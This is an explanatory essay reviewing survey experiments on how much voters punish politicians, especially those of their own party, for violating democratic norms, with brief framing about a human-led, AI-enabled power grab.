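# Do voters punish their own side for violating democracy? The experiments, and what they imply for an AI-enabled power grab

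## How researchers test whether voters defend democracy

Since the late 2010s, political scientists have used survey experiments to measure how much support a politician loses by breaking democratic rules. Respondents either choose between invented candidates or read a short text about a politician and answer questions. The researchers randomly vary whether the candidate or politician has done something undemocratic.

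Researchers began this work because voters who say they support democracy have repeatedly re-elected leaders who weakened it. Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) gives the example of Venezuela, where 70 to 90% of people endorsed democracy as the best system throughout the 2000s while Hugo Chávez was dismantling it. In the United States, more than 85% of people agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, according to Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020), the best-known of these experiments. Newer polls with different wording give lower figures, with 73% in Ipsos' *Two in three Americans say U.S. democracy is in danger of failing* (2026) and 67% in Gallup and the Kettering Foundation's *Is Democracy Working?* (2025), where 23% took a neutral option and only 10% disagreed.

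Hungary shows that voters can remove a leader under whom democracy has declined. Viktor Orbán had governed for two terms by 2019, when Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, downgraded the country from Free to Partly Free. Hungarians kept him in office until April 2026, when the opposition party TISZA won 53% of the vote and 138 of 199 seats, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). This leaves the question of why voters so often keep such leaders in office, or remove them only after as long as sixteen years.

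### Violations, backsliding and the electoral check

A *democratic violation* is an act or stated position of a politician that breaks a principle of free and fair elections, civil liberties, or checks and balances. Graham and Svolik's experiment includes invented candidates who take positions of each kind. One supports a plan to cut polling stations in areas that favor the other party, which would make the election less fair. Another wants to prosecute journalists, which would violate a civil liberty. A third says a governor of his own party should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party appointed, which would remove a check on the governor.

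*Democratic backsliding* is the weakening of democracy by elected leaders, usually in steps that each look legal. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* uses the term more broadly, for any state-led weakening of democratic institutions, including coups. Bermeo argues that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while elected executives have more often expanded their own powers. Svolik counted 197 times that Freedom House downgraded a country between 1973 and 2018. Incumbents had subverted democracy in 88 of these cases, and soldiers had staged a coup in 46. Since the 2000s, takeovers by incumbents have made up about four in five democratic breakdowns. Older democracies are affected too. The research institute V-Dem cut the United States' liberal democracy score from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to figures compiled by Pew Research Center (2026).

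Because backsliding starts from a working democracy, citizens have a defense against it that they lack against a coup. This defense is the *electoral check*, the public's ability to vote out a politician who violates democracy. Svolik contrasts it with Chile in 1973. In February, 73% of survey respondents in Santiago opposed a military government. Seven months later the military took power, and anyone who resisted risked death, torture or prison. Opponents of an elected leader who bends the rules need only vote for someone else, as long as elections remain fair enough for the leader to lose.

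The examples above are all incremental violations, single steps that each come with an excuse. Supporters of strict voter-ID laws, for instance, say they want to prevent fraud. In an open seizure of power, the leader cancels the election or sends troops to close the legislature without offering an excuse. Graham and Svolik deliberately tested incremental violations because backsliding usually happens that way. Someone who tolerates fewer polling stations may not tolerate a cancelled election, so researchers can't infer the second reaction from the first.

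That gap matters for an *AI-enabled power grab*, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain or keep power outside democratic limits. Supporters who would not change their vote over a violation might also be unlikely to strike or march over one, though a power grab could be far more blatant than any violation in these surveys.

### Putting a price on democracy

Asking people directly whether they care about democracy has two problems. Citizens of democracies learn early which answer is respectable, and give it. The more serious problem, in Svolik's account, is that a respondent can rate democracy ten out of ten without giving up anything, whereas a voter whose preferred leader attacks the courts may have to give up a tax cut and a favorite party to defend democracy.

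Support for democracy can weaken when upholding it threatens people's own interests, as in a March 1966 Gallup survey from Argentina that Svolik takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Gallup asked whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists, a movement with a redistributive and labor-friendly program, from future elections. More educated people usually support democracy more, but the best-educated Argentines objected least to the ban. They were also better off and had the most to lose from Peronist policies.

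Asking people directly how much they support democracy helps identify who is more committed to it, but gives a misleading measure of how committed they are. In Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), a podcast interview, Svolik says that people who profess more support for democracy favor democratic candidates more in his experiments, and that those who answer below the midpoint of the scale behave as if they were roughly indifferent.

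To measure how much voters value democracy, researchers make it compete with something else they want. Suppose a voter wants strict limits on immigration, and her candidate proposes to prosecute journalists. If she leaves him for a rival who is nearly as strict, but stays with him when the rival would open the borders, then press freedom is worth more to her than the small policy difference and less than the large one. How much a voter must give up on policy to defend democracy depends on the alternatives, which may partly explain what happened in Hungary. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in 2026, was a former insider of Orbán's party, Fidesz, as Axios reported in *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), so a conservative Hungarian could vote against Orbán without moving far on policy.

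### How the experiments work

The main tool is the *candidate-choice experiment*, also called a conjoint, in which people choose between invented candidates whose attributes the researchers assign at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out the statistical method for political scientists in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. They objected that when researchers change a complicated description in a classical survey experiment, they cannot tell which part of it changed people's responses. A conjoint varies many parts separately, so researchers can estimate the effect of each.

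Graham and Svolik's version ran in two waves in August and September 2018, with 1,691 American respondents in the main experiment. In the first wave, people reported their party, rated sixteen policy positions, and judged whether various political practices were democratic. In the second wave, one to three weeks later, the same people chose between two candidates for a state legislature, sixteen times. The descriptions gave each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience and party, one economic and one social policy, and one further position or action. This last item was a violation of democracy for some candidates and something bland for others, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

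Eleven of the sixteen choices made up the core of the design. In four of them, both candidates had a bland record, as a baseline, and in the other seven, one candidate had committed a violation. The wording avoided loaded terms such as "gerrymandering" (drawing district boundaries to favor a party), so respondents had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong. Because the violation was one item among many, they also had less reason to guess what the researchers were studying and adjust their answers.

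Random assignment lets researchers test whether violating democracy causes a candidate to lose votes. Real politicians who break the rules also differ from their rivals in charisma, party, money and much else, and nobody can fully separate these influences after an election. In the experiments, a computer assigns violations to candidates at random, so candidates with a violation are on average as old, experienced and conservative as those without one. If the violators then receive fewer votes, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers can conclude that the violation caused it.

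Researchers usually report the *average effect of an attribute*, which is the change in a candidate's chance of winning a vote when one attribute changes, averaged over all respondents and all the combinations of other attributes they saw. A drop of ten points could mean that one voter in ten always abandons a violator, or that every voter becomes slightly less likely to choose him. The average also depends on the mix of contests. A respondent choosing between two candidates of her own party can reject the violator without voting for the other party, so if researchers include many such pairs, the average will show more punishment than a general election would. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, pooled the results of many conjoints and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behavior, but warned that the simple average obscures an important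 subset of contests.

A *vignette experiment* is simpler. Researchers write several versions of a short story, give each respondent one at random, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the answers between groups. A study in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) used much the same procedure. Some American partisans received information about deceptive AI use by a Democratic candidate, others about deceptive AI use by a Republican, and a control group received neither. All three groups then rated the parties. Vignettes let researchers describe an event at more length and ask separately about disapproval, warmth and voting. But they often lack a rival candidate, which makes it hard to see what the respondent would have to give up to punish a violation.

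### What a ten-point loss means

In this literature, *punishment* is the support a politician loses because of a violation. The measure is easy to misread, as an invented example shows. Suppose that voters from a candidate's own party make half of the choices involving him, and voters from the opposing party make the other half. He wins 50 of 100 choices when his record is clean and 40 of 100 when he has committed a violation, so the punishment is 10 percentage points.

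| Who is choosing | Wins without the violation | Wins with it | Loss in points | Share of his supporters who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own party (50 choices) | 40 | 37 | 6 | 7.5% |
| The opposing party (50 choices) | 10 | 3 | 14 | 70% |
| Everyone (100 choices) | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The candidate has lost a fifth of his votes, but 7 of the 10 lost votes came from people in the other party who had been willing to cross over for him. To them he is an *out-partisan*, a politician of the opposing party, and dropping him means returning to their own party's candidate. To voters in his own party he is a *co-partisan*, and only 3 of the 40 who would have backed him switched to the other party's candidate. Voting for the other party's candidate instead of a co-partisan is called *defection*, and it is the loss that a popular leader with a loyal base has most to fear.

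The choice of denominator changes the figure in real data too. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, a violation reduced candidates' support among voters of their own party by 8.3 points. That same loss was 13.1% of the voters who would otherwise have stayed loyal. Both figures are net, so if the violation also attracted a few voters, somewhat more left than the figures show.

Whether losing votes defeats a candidate depends on their starting vote share. A candidate who started at 65% would still win after losing ten points, but one who started at 50% would not.

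### Four responses to a violation

The researchers often describe voters who stay with their candidate as tolerating the violation. *Tolerance* here means continuing to support a politician despite a violation, whether or not the voter approves of it. It can cover three different states of mind.

A voter may fail to punish a violation because she never heard of it, or because she did not see it as undemocratic. Svolik tries to rule out the second possibility by first asking respondents about the same practices in a foreign setting. He told Democracy Paradox that respondents might rate a prime minister abroad who wants to prosecute a journalist over a corruption story, then about fifteen minutes later meet a candidate at home with the same idea. If a respondent called the practice undemocratic abroad but still votes for the candidate, ignorance is a poor explanation. Svolik reports that most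 people fall into this group, though he regards the exact proportions as an open question.

Or the voter may approve, and like the candidate better for having attacked the courts or the press. This seems to be rare. Svolik has now run his experiments in about twenty countries, and he says that it is very hard to find even a subgroup that rewards undemocratic behavior on average. (An average near zero could still conceal some people who do.)

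The third possibility is that the voter disapproves but votes the same way. *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2025) describes a Polish experiment in which respondents firmly disliked attacks on core electoral institutions, even by their own party's politicians, but did not change their vote. Similarly, American partisans in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* saw their own party's deceptive use of AI as a breach of norms but did not rate the party lower for it.

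In a two-candidate choice, only the fourth response, defection, shows up as a lost vote for a co-partisan. The first three look identical, although they call for different remedies. Better information might move a voter who has not noticed the violation, but would do little for one who already disapproves and thinks the other party is worse. A two-candidate choice also leaves out voters who would rather stay home, so Graham and Svolik asked separately about turnout. They found that the more strongly respondents preferred a candidate who had committed a violation, the more likely they were to say they would abstain.

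## The trade-off between democracy, party and policy

A voter who abandons her party's candidate for violating democratic rules usually gives up policies she wanted. Graham and Svolik model this trade-off mathematically, which helps explain how the same public can punish a violation heavily in one election and hardly at all in the next. They assume that voters disagree about taxes and immigration but all prefer a candidate who respects democratic rules, just as all prefer one who is honest. Political scientists call a trait like this a *valence* issue.

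### The voter's calculation

Place a single policy issue on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The voter's favorite policy is the point x, and the candidate's platform is the point p. Her payoff from that candidate is

payoff = −α(x − p)² − δM

The first term is a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the two points, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The weight α (alpha) is how much she cares about the issue. In the second term, M is how undemocratic the candidate is, with 0 for a clean record and 1 for an ordinary violation, and δ (delta) is how much she cares about democracy. With several issues, each has its own distance term, and party can count as one of the issues.

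Now suppose candidate 1 stands at p₁, to the right of candidate 2 at p₂, and only candidate 1 has committed a violation. The voter stays with him if his policy advantage at least makes up for it:

α[(x − p₂)² − (x − p₁)²] ≥ δ

Multiplying out the squares turns the left side into α(p₁ − p₂)(2x − p₁ − p₂). Solving for x then gives the position of the *swing voter*, who is exactly indifferent between the two:

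x = (p₁ + p₂)/2 + δ / [2α(p₁ − p₂)]

The first part is the midpoint between the platforms, where the electorate would split if neither candidate violated democracy. The second part is how far candidate 1's violation moves that split onto his side of the midpoint. Everyone between the midpoint and the swing voter prefers his policies but votes against him because of the violation.

Graham and Svolik (2019) illustrate this in their appendix with α = 8, δ = 2 and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2. The violation moves the swing voter from the midpoint, 0, to 2 / (2 × 8 × 0.4) = 0.3125. If the platforms are at 0.4 and −0.4 instead, the same violation moves the swing voter only to 2 / (2 × 8 × 0.8), or about 0.156. If voters were spread evenly along the line, candidate 1 would lose 15.6 points in the first election and 7.8 in the second, even though voters are equally attached to democracy in both.

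In the first election, candidate 1's policies are worth 1.6 more than his rival's to a voter at 0.25. That is less than the 2 she loses through the violation, so she stops supporting him. In the second election, his policies are worth 3.2 more to her than his rival's, so she keeps supporting him. The difference has grown because his rival's policies have become much worse for her, while his own have moved only slightly away from her.

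Polarization among voters weakens the electoral check too. If voters feel more strongly about policy, α rises and the swing voter moves back toward the midpoint. If they cluster at the two ends of the line, fewer of them are in the range where a violation changes votes. And if voters on the right on taxes are also on the right on immigration, a candidate's advantages on the two issues add up instead of partly canceling.

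Worse violations have a higher M. With the platforms at plus and minus 0.2, a violation four times as bad would move the swing voter to 1.25, past the end of the line, and candidate 1 would lose every voter. So even in this model, voters who punish a small violation weakly may punish a large one heavily, depending on how much worse they consider it.

Real voters are less predictable than this, so Graham and Svolik add a random element to each payoff, which replaces the sharp dividing line with probabilities. In their example, a voter at 0.156 would support candidate 1 with a probability of 73% if he respects democracy and 27% if he violates it. For a voter far out at 0.8, the probabilities are about 99% and 96%. The voters most likely to abandon him over a violation are therefore those who only mildly preferred him.

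### What respondents saw

To test the model, Graham and Svolik needed candidates whose policies and democratic records varied independently. Each candidate had one economic position, on income taxes or school funding, and one social position, on immigration or marijuana. Each issue had four options, from very liberal to very conservative. The immigration options ranged from having local police refuse to help federal authorities to having them actively search for unauthorized immigrants.

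In one example from the appendix, a 50-year-old Republican business executive who wanted licensed shops to sell marijuana faced a 40-year-old Democratic lawyer who wanted to ban the drug for everyone. The Democrat had also violated a democratic principle, having "supported a proposal to reduce the number of polling stations" in Republican areas.

In the first wave of the survey, the vast majority of respondents had rated these same practices as undemocratic, so few are likely to have chosen a violator because they didn't know this. But the wording was so neutral that some may have overlooked the line or failed to connect it with their earlier answer.

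### Three numbers from one experiment

Across all the main contests, Graham and Svolik found that a violation cut a candidate's share of the choices from 50.0% to 38.3%. This 11.7-point penalty (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 13.5) is the figure most often quoted from the study. The contests include some within a single party, which raise the average penalty, and many candidates who would be rare in real life, such as a Republican well to the left of his Democratic opponent.

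To approximate a real general election, Graham and Svolik first kept only the contests between a Democrat and a Republican, then removed pairs with identical platforms, and finally kept only those in which the Republican was to the right of the Democrat on both policies. The penalty fell from 11.7 points to 3.5. The second estimate is less precise because it is based on far fewer choices, but the model predicts a fall when party and policy favor the same candidate. The 3.5-point penalty is also close to the 3.6 points that a Republican in Montana lost among election-day voters in 2017 after assaulting a reporter. Most members of the U.S. House win by enough to survive a loss of that size.

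The third number is the 13.1% defection among a candidate's own supporters. In contests between the parties, 63.05% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both records were clean, and 54.76% did when he had committed a violation, so the share who left is

(63.05 − 54.76) / 63.05 = 13.1%

Voters who had crossed party lines to support a candidate were much more likely to abandon that candidate. Support for candidates from the other party fell from 36.95% to 24.36%, a relative drop of 34.1%.

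Even 13.1% is probably too high for a typical general election. It comes from contests in which the computer assigned policies at random, so the other party's candidate often had the more attractive platform. That also helps explain why only 63% chose their own party to begin with. The overall penalty in these contests was 10.4 points, and it dropped to 3.5 only when the candidates held their parties' usual policies. Graham and Svolik do not give a separate defection rate for co-partisans in those most realistic contests, which would be the most useful figure for the case of a popular leader with a loyal party.

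### Who leaves and who stays

The appendix breaks the results down by strength of partisanship. "Leaners" are people who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party.

| Respondents | Chose own party, both records clean | Chose own party, own candidate violated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 66.5% | 59.6% |
| Other Democrats | 55.5% | 51.3% |
| Democratic leaners | 57.1% | 44.4% |
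| Republican leaners | 57.7% | 47.4% |
| Other Republicans | 59.9% | 46.5% |
| Strong Republicans | 71.2% | 65.1% |

When their own party's candidate violated democratic principles, enough leaners in both parties defected to defeat that candidate, but a clear majority of strong partisans would still have elected the violator.

It is less certain that strong partisans are more forgiving. Combining the two parties, Graham and Svolik found that an undemocratic candidate from the voter's own party lost 6.6 points among strong partisans, 8.8 among weaker ones and 11.5 among leaners, but their formal test could not rule out chance. They estimated that each step up in partisan strength reduced the penalty by 2.8 points, with a confidence interval running from a 2.2-point increase to a 7.6-point reduction. There is firmer evidence that strong partisans are more loyal to begin with, so a candidate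 who suffers an ordinary penalty still keeps a majority of them.

Graham and Svolik report that centrists punish violations at four times the rate of extremists, 12.9 points against 3.0. They call a respondent a centrist if she saw little policy difference between the two candidates. The same person could be a centrist in one contest and an extremist in the next, depending on which platforms the computer drew. The result therefore reflects the choice a voter faces as much as her temperament.

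The 3.0-point drop also averages two very different groups. Few respondents who strongly disliked the violator's policies supported him to begin with, and his share among them went from 13.0% to 12.6%. Among those who strongly liked his policies, it fell from 87.0% to 81.4%. Both groups were small, and the confidence interval for the combined drop runs from −4.1 to 11.1 points, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. His support fell most among people who moderately preferred his policies, from 70.2% to 49.6%. This fits the model well, since these voters had support to withdraw and an acceptable alternative.

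The best evidence on polarization comes from comparing contests by how far apart the candidates' platforms were. When the platforms were identical, or differed in ways that canceled out, a candidate who violated democracy lost 15.9 points. The loss was 11 to 12 points at intermediate distances, and 3.5 points when the platforms were two steps apart on the four-step policy scale. This time the decline was statistically significant, and it held when Graham and Svolik dropped all contests in which the candidates shared a position. Because the computer had set the platforms at random, the smaller penalties cannot be due to different kinds of people facing the more polarized choices.

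### Which violations cost the most

Candidates lost votes for every violation, but more for some than for others. The table shows the average loss for each, relative to a bland record, and for two personal scandals that Graham and Svolik included for comparison.

| What the candidate did or supported | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Convicted of underpaying federal income taxes | 21.1 |
| Reported to have had several extramarital affairs | 17.1 |
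| Prosecuting journalists who accuse the governor without revealing sources | 16.1 |
| Ignoring unfavorable rulings by judges the other party appointed | 14.1 |
| Cutting polling stations in areas that support the other party | 12.8 |
| Redrawing districts to gain 10 extra seats | 12.5 |
| Redrawing districts to gain 2 extra seats | 10.6 |
| Governing by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate | 10.5 |
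| Banning rallies by far-left or far-right groups in the state capital | 10.2 |

The comparison with scandals is a little unfair. The tax cheat has a criminal conviction, whereas most of the undemocratic candidates have only said what a governor should do or supported a plan, and voters may discount talk. The difference between the effects of an affair and of prosecuting journalists is also within the margin of error, though the tax conviction clearly lost candidates more support than any of the violations did.

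Familiarity may also affect how much respondents punish a violation. The appendix gives a recent American example for most of the violations. For gerrymandering, the example is Maryland's former governor Martin O'Malley, a Democrat, who acknowledged that he had hoped to move a seat to his party when the state redrew its districts in 2011. Graham and Svolik knew of no contemporary American case of prosecuting journalists as flagrant as what their candidate proposes. Respondents punished that proposal most and gerrymandering, a long-standing American practice, much less. This gives some hope that voters would react to something new and shocking, but it is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only seven violations, which differ in many other ways.

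The two redistricting plans allow a cleaner test of whether voters punish worse violations more, because they differ only in the number of seats. Candidates lost just 1.9 points more for taking ten seats than for taking two, a difference that could be due to chance. If voters responded to all violations this way, M would rise slowly with severity, and a leader would lose little support even for a large step toward one-party rule. But many people still see taking ten seats in a state legislature as ordinary politics, so this result is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a cancelled election.

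### The weight on democracy

The choices also allow Graham and Svolik to estimate the weights in their model. They use logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several influences at once. It shows how a respondent's probability of choosing a candidate changes with the two candidates' differences on democracy, economic policy, social policy and party. After putting the four on a common scale, they express each one's influence as a share of the total:

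- social policy, 32.8%
- economic policy, 27.1%
- party, 22.0%
- democracy, 18.1%

The 18% is the relative influence of a typical difference in democratic record between these particular candidates, not the share of Americans who put democracy first. If Graham and Svolik had given the candidates more extreme policies, the shares for policy would have risen and the share for democracy would have fallen, even with the same respondents. The four influences together account for about 80% of the systematic variation in the choices, so age, race, gender and profession mattered little by comparison.

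A second set of estimates is easier to interpret because it compares avoiding a violator with other things voters want. To avoid a violator, the average voter would accept an economic policy about half the length of the scale further from her ideal, or a social policy nearly that much further. Avoiding a violator is worth 0.815 times as much to her as having a candidate from her own party. So if two candidates had equally good policies, a typical voter would choose a violator from her own party over a non-violator from the other party.

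She would be close to switching, though. On these estimates, the other party's candidate could win her vote by being about a ninth of the scale closer to her on economic policy. That seldom happens when the parties are far apart, because the other party's candidate then usually has the policies she likes less. In this experiment, party loyalty alone only narrowly outweighs a violation, and much of a violator's protection comes from the policies associated with the party.

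Graham and Svolik get nearly the same estimates when they replace the yes-or-no measure of a violation with each respondent's earlier rating of how undemocratic it was. But the estimates change when they allow voters to apply a different standard to each party, because respondents were 48.4% more lenient toward violations by their own side.

### Where voters disagree about what counts

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran a similar candidate-choice experiment at about the same time, in 2018. According to the University of Rochester, Democrats and Republicans in the study both valued independent courts, neutral investigations of politicians and political compromise, but disagreed strongly about voting rights and equal access. Graham and Svolik saw the study as support for their conclusion that voters punish violations of democracy, but other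 considerations, above all party, can outweigh the punishment.

Members of the same team then compared the choices of citizens with those of top campaign donors, who can withdraw money as well as votes (Carey, Clayton and colleagues, *Who will defend democracy?*, 2022). In the 2020 preprint, they report that both groups punished violations regardless of the candidate's party, except on voter-ID laws. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to the same position on those laws, and the donors were more divided than the citizens.

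This is a problem for the assumption that everybody dislikes a violation. A voter who believes ID checks keep elections honest has nothing to tolerate in a candidate who wants them. For her, M is zero or negative, so a higher δ would not make her abandon the candidate.

Graham and Svolik's respondents were far more united about polling stations. Candidates who wanted to close them in the other party's areas won 37.9% of choices among Democrats and 37.8% among Republicans. The parties probably agreed more here than on voter-ID laws because the wording makes the partisan purpose obvious. The experiment avoids loaded terms that would alert voters, but its neutral language also leaves out any reassuring excuse for the closures. A real politician would talk about saving money or preventing fraud, and might well lose fewer votes than the invented one.

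### Whether prosperity competes with democracy too

If people will trade democratic principles for policy, they might also trade them for a better standard of living. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, examined this with 623 Americans in August 2024. In each of five rounds, respondents picked which of two countries, rather than two candidates, was closer to their ideal democracy.

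The countries varied in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. Each could be good for everyone, favor people like the respondent, or put them at a disadvantage. For the economy, either everyone's needs were met, people like the respondent were wealthy, or they were poor.

On average, respondents preferred the version that was good for everyone on all four features, including the economy. They preferred a country where everyone's needs were met to one where people like them were rich, so the results don't suggest that voters can simply be bribed. But the economy had a large effect. When everyone's needs were met, respondents chose a country more than half the time, whichever version of the rule of law it had. When people like them were poor, they chose it no more than 55% of the time, even if the law treated everyone equally.

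Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that commitment to democratic principles depends on material well-being. Northwestern University (2026), where they work, announced the result with the phrase "money talks". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because respondents would choose a country with good courts less often if people like them were poor there, even if they valued the rule of law just as much. Showing that hardship weakens the commitment itself requires comparing how much good courts add to a country's appeal when people like the respondent are well off and when they are poor.

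Mortenson and Nisbet did run a test of this kind, and found that the effect of each democratic principle varied with the state of the economy. They acknowledge that the test cannot establish whether the economy changes the value of the principles or the other way round. Some variation would appear even if people's commitment to the principles never changed. In Graham and Svolik's model, a violation shifts few votes once other considerations have nearly settled the choice, even though δ stays the same. A very good or very bad economy could limit the effect of the principles in a similar way.

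The study also leaves out the elements that matter most when a leader breaks the rules. It had no party, no candidate and no offer of benefits in exchange for accepting violations, so participants never had to decide whether to keep a president who raised wages and jailed journalists. Mortenson and Nisbet show that Americans weigh prosperity alongside democratic principles when they imagine a country, but not that prosperity would lead them to tolerate a leader's violations, or how its influence compares with that of party.

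Mortenson and Nisbet nevertheless use their results to explain why Democratic warnings about democracy failed in the 2024 presidential election. They cite an NBC exit poll in which Donald Trump won the voters who thought democracy was threatened, by 52% to 47%, and argue that voters under economic strain cared more about the cost of living. But many of those who saw a threat may have thought it came from the Democrats, in which case they were not giving up democracy for lower prices.

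## Double standards between the parties, and what drives them

A voter who stays with an undemocratic candidate of her own party may be making the trade-off described above, in which she gives the violation its full weight but gives her party more. Or she may have a *partisan double standard*, meaning she judges the same violation more leniently when her own side commits it.

Suppose one voter gives candidates from her own party 3 extra points and takes 2 points off any candidate who violates democracy. She still prefers an undemocratic co-partisan to a democratic opponent by 1 point. A second voter gives her own party only 1.5 extra points, but takes off 1 point for a co-partisan's violation and 2 for an opponent's. She also stays with her party's undemocratic candidate, by half a point. The two voters differ when they can choose a democratic candidate from their own party instead. The first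 would accept policies up to 2 points worse to avoid the violator, while the second would accept policies only up to 1 point worse.

### Contests within one party

Contests between two candidates from the same party can reveal a double standard because party loyalty favors neither candidate. If loyalty were the only thing protecting an undemocratic Democrat, Democratic voters would punish him in these contests as heavily as Republican voters do.

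In Graham and Svolik's experiment, a violation lowered a candidate's support by 13.3 points when both candidates were from the same party and by 10.4 points when they were from different parties. The 2.9-point difference is barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 6.1). Its direction fits a trade-off between party and democracy, since some voters seem to punish a violation only when doing so doesn't hurt their party.

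But a double standard remained, with voters in each party punishing their own undemocratic candidates less than the other party's voters did. This casts doubt on the safeguard of primaries, where American parties choose their candidates. The voters who would punish a violator most belong to the other party, and most states don't let them vote in his primary.

Self-interest could also explain the result. Most of the invented violations help the candidate's own party, for instance by closing polling stations where its opponents live. A Republican who judges a Democrat with such a plan is one of the intended victims. She may punish him more than she would a Republican because she stands to lose, even if she thinks the violation is equally wrong from either party. The experiment cannot separate self-interest from a biased sense of right and wrong.

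### The bias parameter

To measure the double standard, Graham and Svolik change the last term of the voter's payoff:

payoff = −α(x − p)² − δ(1 − πI)M

Here I is 1 if the candidate belongs to the voter's party and 0 otherwise. The voter's penalty for an ordinary violation is δ for an opponent, as before, and δ(1 − π) for a co-partisan. The bias parameter π is the share of the penalty that the voter waives for her own side. A fully principled voter (π = 0) punishes both parties alike, while a purely partisan one (π = 1) punishes only opponents.

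The estimate comes from the same kind of logistic regression as the weights in the previous section, but with a separate weight for violations by co-partisans. Comparing the two weights gives π = 0.484 (confidence interval 0.358 to 0.605), so the average American is neither fully principled nor purely partisan. A co-partisan's violation counts about half as much (0.516 times) as an opponent's, so it would have to be nearly twice as serious to count equally.

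In the earlier numerical example, the double standard protects a candidate among his own voters about as much as doubling the distance between the platforms would, even before counting their loyalty to the party. With α = 8, δ = 2 and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2, a violation moved the swing voter to 0.3125. For the candidate's co-partisans, the penalty is only 2 × 0.516, or about 1.03, which moves the swing voter to 0.161. Doubling the distance between the platforms moved the swing voter to 0.156.

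The same average could arise if every voter waives about half the penalty for their own side, or if half of voters waive all of it and the rest waive none. A leader would have more to fear in the second case, because many of his own supporters would judge him as strictly as they judge his opponents.

### When one's own party governs

Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay studied the double standard by asking about policies instead of candidates. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022), they gave Americans hypothetical scenarios in which their own party was either in or out of power. Support for policies that erode democratic norms was higher when the respondent's party governed, a pattern they call "democratic hypocrisy." The increase was larger among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party. Respondents who showed this pattern endorsed the policy itself, which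 goes further than tolerating it.

*It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) tests whether the same happens under real presidents, using American surveys from 2006 to 2021, a period with two Republican and two Democratic presidents. One question, from the AmericasBarometer survey, asked whether the president could sometimes be justified in shutting down Congress. About 11% of partisans said yes when the other party held the White House, and about 27% when their own party did, a difference of 15.8 points.

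The gap was much wider under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one house of Congress. Adding up the coefficients in their regression gives these levels of support:

| | President's party controls Congress | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the president's party | 21.8% | 35.3% |
| Supporters of the other party | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Gap in points | 10.0 | 26.6 |

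Littvay and colleagues suggest that supporters become frustrated when Congress blocks their president. Republican support for shutting down Congress had doubled by 2019, after Democrats took the House, and Democratic support had risen in the same way after Republicans took the House in 2011. But the surveys under divided government, in 2012, 2014 and 2019, all took place more than two years into a presidency. Littvay and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead forget over time what life was like under the other party's president. The fairly wide gap in 2006, when George W. Bush was in his second term and his party still controlled Congress, fits this second explanation better.

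Shutting down Congress would be an open seizure of power, so these answers suggest that the double standard extends beyond incremental violations. But the wording makes it easy to agree, because anyone who can imagine a single emergency that would justify closing Congress should say yes, even if they would oppose every closure a president is likely to attempt. Most of the president's own supporters also did not agree, even under divided government.

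Littvay and colleagues also asked about sixteen violations of democratic norms in August 2020, under Donald Trump, and again in December 2021, under Joe Biden. The violations included governing by executive order, banning protests and ignoring court rulings. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. Each survey drew its own sample from an online panel, so the results show how the parties changed rather than how individuals did. A majority rejected every violation except governing by executive order.

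One result went the other way, with Republicans becoming more willing to accept a candidate's refusal to recognize an election outcome after their party had lost the presidency. That still fits a partisan double standard, because rejecting the outcome helps the party that lost, while stronger executive power helps the party that won.

### Ideology, leaders and foreign help

Partisans might excuse a violation because it helps their party win, because it helps enact their policies, or because their leaders have signalled that it is acceptable. *The partisan nature of support for democratic backsliding* (Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin, 2022) compared these explanations in a 2019 candidate-choice experiment in the United States and Canada. Respondents chose between candidates of the same party, some of whom wanted to loosen the restraints that legislatures and courts place on the executive.

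Partisans of every party in both countries were willing to choose such candidates. Wanting an advantage over the other party explained this only among strong Republicans. Ideology played a role in both countries, at least on abortion, where partisans accepted weaker checks to get the policy they wanted. They made this trade-off even with no rival party on the ballot.

There was also some evidence that voters follow their leaders. Republicans who approved of Trump's presidency were much less likely than other Republicans to punish undemocratic candidates. But the researchers could not assign approval of Trump at random, so people who cared little about checks and balances may instead have found Trump more appealing.

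Leaders' words have a clearer effect in Tomz and Weeks' experiments on candidates who seek help from abroad. *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* describes these experiments, which come from a 2023 survey of American adults. Respondents read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for an endorsement, political advertising or an investigation of his opponent. Even when they knew for certain that their own party's candidate had done this, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans preferred him.

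Some of the quarter of each party who preferred the opponent would have done so without the request, so the better measure is the change from a candidate who made no request. On that measure, Tomz and Weeks found a small loss of support, but enough to swing a close election. The loss was smaller when the candidate approached an ally such as Canada instead of a country like China or Russia, and when he offered nothing in return. It was also smaller when party leaders defended him or cast doubt on whether the request had happened, even though the other side replied.

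The lost votes came from swing voters and members of the candidate's own party, because few voters in the other party would have supported him in the first place. This is probably closer to a real presidential election than Graham and Svolik's contests, in which randomly assigned policies led many people to cross party lines.

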